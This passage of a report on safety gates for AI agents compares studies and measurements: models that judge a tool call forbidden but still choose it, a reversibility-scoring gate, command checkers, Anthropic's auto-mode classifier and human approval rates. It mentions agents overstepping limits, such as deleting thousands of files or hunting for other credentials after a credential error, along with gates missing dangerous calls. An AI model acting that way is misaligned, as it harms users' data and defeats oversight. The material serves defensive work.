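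The second row of the table is a different problem, because the agent sees no sign that another reservation exists. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read looks the same whether there is one match or two, the agent can't be more careful when there are two. Instructing the agent to ask whenever in doubt doesn't solve this. When agents used a search like this, the instruction made most of them more hesitant, but about equally so in both cases.

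The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a set of simulated shop conversations. When the shop's search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Requiring a matching street address before the search returned any account prevented all of these errors, and agents completed as many tasks as they did without the second customer. The address check assumes that the customer knows the address and gives it truthfully, but it is still a better remedy than a more cautious model because the agent never receives the wrong account.

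### Judging an action unsafe and choosing it anyway

Perhaps an agent that can recognise a forbidden action will also avoid it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested this on three openly available models. In each scenario, a tool call was possible but broke a stated policy. The researchers asked each model whether to allow or block the call. Separately, they gave it the same scenario and measured which of several tool calls it was most likely to choose. Among 60 scenarios, they counted those in which the model correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred it:

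| Model | Judged correctly but still preferred the forbidden call |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 60 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 of 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60 of 60 |

The researchers found that information about the policy is still present in the model when it chooses an action, so a loss of that information doesn't explain the choice. A simple program could use the numbers the model computes internally while choosing to tell forbidden calls from permitted ones well above chance.

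The researchers then altered the model's internal numbers directly. One change pushed the model strongly toward answering "block", but it affected the model's choice of action only 1 to 4 percent as much as a change of the same size aimed at that choice. The safety judgment and the choice of action seem to depend on largely separate parts of the computation, so training a model to give better safety judgments may do little to improve its behavior.

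However, putting the word "block" into the text that the model reads strongly affected its choice. An operator can therefore have a separate check add its verdict to the conversation, though it is safer to have ordinary code refuse the call, just as ordinary code was the reliable way to end an agent's loop. The researchers tested only fairly small models, and they measured the models' preferences without letting them carry out the calls.

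### A gate that looks for an undo

Because agents are unreliable judges of their own actions, a gate outside the model can decide which calls go through. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built one that tries to work out how to undo a call before allowing it. A person first writes down, for each tool, what reverses it and how well. Before a call runs, ordinary code searches these rules for a sequence of undo steps, checks any conditions against the current database and scores each step:

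- An exact undo scores w, the rule writer's confidence in the rule, which is at most 1.
- An undo that works only under a certain condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- A step that nobody can undo, or that affects outsiders, scores 0.

The score for a whole sequence is its lowest step score, and the gate blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose the rental firm's agent is set to reserve a car and buy insurance for it. Cancelling the reservation scores 0.99. Cancelling the insurance costs a small fee, so with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 it scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The sequence therefore scores 0.855, and the gate allows both calls. If the agent also has to email the customer, that step scores 0, so the gate blocks the whole sequence.

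Scoring a plan by its least reversible step exposes a step that can't be undone, which an average would hide among several easily undone ones. But the score doesn't add up across steps, so a plan with 50 small cancellation fees gets the same score as a plan with one.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer-service tasks in three industries, with up to 150 runs for each combination of model and industry. Each cell below gives the average reward, from 0 to 1, without the gate and then with it:

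| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

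The reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline tasks, the gate raised the reward for the four weaker models and lowered it for the two stronger ones. In retail, it lowered the reward for every model except the weakest, probably because it blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers often request. The gate blocked these actions because they affect outsiders.

The reward measures how well the agent did its task, so it can't show how much harm the gate prevented. If the gate blocks a return that the customer wanted, the reward falls although no harm was likely. If it blocks a call that would have damaged another customer's booking, the reward may not change, because the agent might have failed the task anyway. Measuring harm would require someone to label each of the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, which nobody has done.

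Another comparison makes it doubtful that the search for an undo caused the gains. For Qwen3 8B on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed every rule except those for exact undos. The airline rules included none of that kind, so the gate blocked almost every change. The reward rose by 0.087 with this gate and by 0.080 with the full rules. The difference is well within chance, but blocking almost every change worked at least as well as checking for reversibility. The gate also never tests the undo it finds, so a wrong rule could let an irreversible call through.

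### Checking a command before it runs

A more limited gate checks only whether a command is valid. Althoubi's *Look Before You Leap* (September 2026) collected 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid and the rest contained a deliberate error. Ordinary code checked each command's syntax, whether the program existed and whether it accepted the options given.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
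|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| The same, plus options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but ignoring one ambiguous kind of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All the false alarms came from valid options that the checker had failed to find in the programs' help pages. The check usually took less than three milliseconds, so it could run before every command.

These rates would look worse in practice, because four-fifths of the test commands were invalid. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands and 1 percent are invalid. With the second set of checks, the gate catches about 96 of the 100 invalid commands but also flags 990 of the 9,900 valid ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Althoubi therefore suggests that the exact checks block commands and the options check only issue warnings.

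The checks don't test whether a command does what the user wanted or whether anyone can reverse the result, so they would have passed a correctly written command to run the script that deleted 48,218 files. They are more useful against silent mistakes, where a command or edit appears to work but does the wrong thing. In a second test, Althoubi simulated files that had shifted by one line since the agent read them. Edits addressed by line number damaged 99.1 percent of the files without any error message. Edits that quoted the text they were replacing either found the right place or failed visibly, as long as the software required an exact and unique match.

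### Gates that weigh consent

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user agreed to, and fixed rules can't easily determine that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that uses a language model to judge this. The gate doesn't check file reads, or edits to the project, where version control keeps the old text. For most other calls, the model first decides quickly, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the call, it reconsiders with explicit reasoning. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a call.

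Anthropic measured both stages:

| | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous calls through. With only 52 real examples, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

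In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, but the gate sometimes treated such a request as permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate, partly because the gate doesn't check edits to project files.

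One of the gate's rules blocks an agent that meets a credential error and starts searching files for other credentials, which closely matches the PocketOS case. The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor, a different company's product, so this gate could not have stopped it.

### What human approvers catch

Human approval is the traditional safeguard, and many methods in earlier sections fall back on it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a practice environment. Partway through, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run.

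The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The automatic gate blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with people getting used to clicking "approve". But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low rejection rate, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

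Anthropic sells the product and wanted to justify making the gate its default. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may well have been less careful than people guarding their own database. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the gate involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The gate did better here too, but users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have differed in other respects.

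A tired reviewer checking the commands that the gate allows would add very little. The gate allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected six of those, or about 5 percent. If people and the gate made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have rejected about 16, so the commands that the gate missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise as well.

A person is more likely to think about a single plan than about an agent's fiftieth command. When the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, and a plan to "rebuild the test copy" wouldn't have shown that the script followed links. Experienced users seem to agree that individual approvals are less useful. They approve fewer steps but interrupt more often when something looks wrong, according to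 Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, although interrupting would have been too late at PocketOS.

### How many requests a person can examine

Anthropic doesn't report how long users take to answer a request, but a rough calculation shows how quickly the work exceeds one person's time. If a reviewer spends S seconds of each hour on requests and needs t seconds to examine one properly, the number per hour is:

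N = S / t

Suppose a reviewer needs 90 seconds to open a payment record, compare the amount and recipient with the original request, and find out whether anyone could reverse the payment. If the reviewer spends 50 minutes of every hour on this work, they can examine about 33 payments an hour. If they were reviewing simple commands that take 20 seconds each, they could examine 150.

An agent that asks for permission every 30 seconds makes 120 requests an hour. Anthropic found that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. At that rate, each person would get 2,400 requests a week, and spending 90 seconds on each would take 60 hours. Many people also run several agents at once. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and only checks in when necessary. If four agents each sent 120 requests an hour, the reviewer would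 have 7.5 seconds for each request.

Human review becomes manageable if reviewers see only the irreversible actions. Suppose four agents make 2,000 calls an hour between them and 0.8 percent are irreversible, the rate Anthropic estimated for its API. A perfect gate would send the reviewer 16 requests, which take 24 minutes to review. If the gate also wrongly flagged 10 percent of the other calls, it would add about 198 requests and five hours of work. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, it would add only eight requests and 12 minutes. A gate that flags too many reversible calls can therefore force the reviewer to go back to approving requests without reading them.
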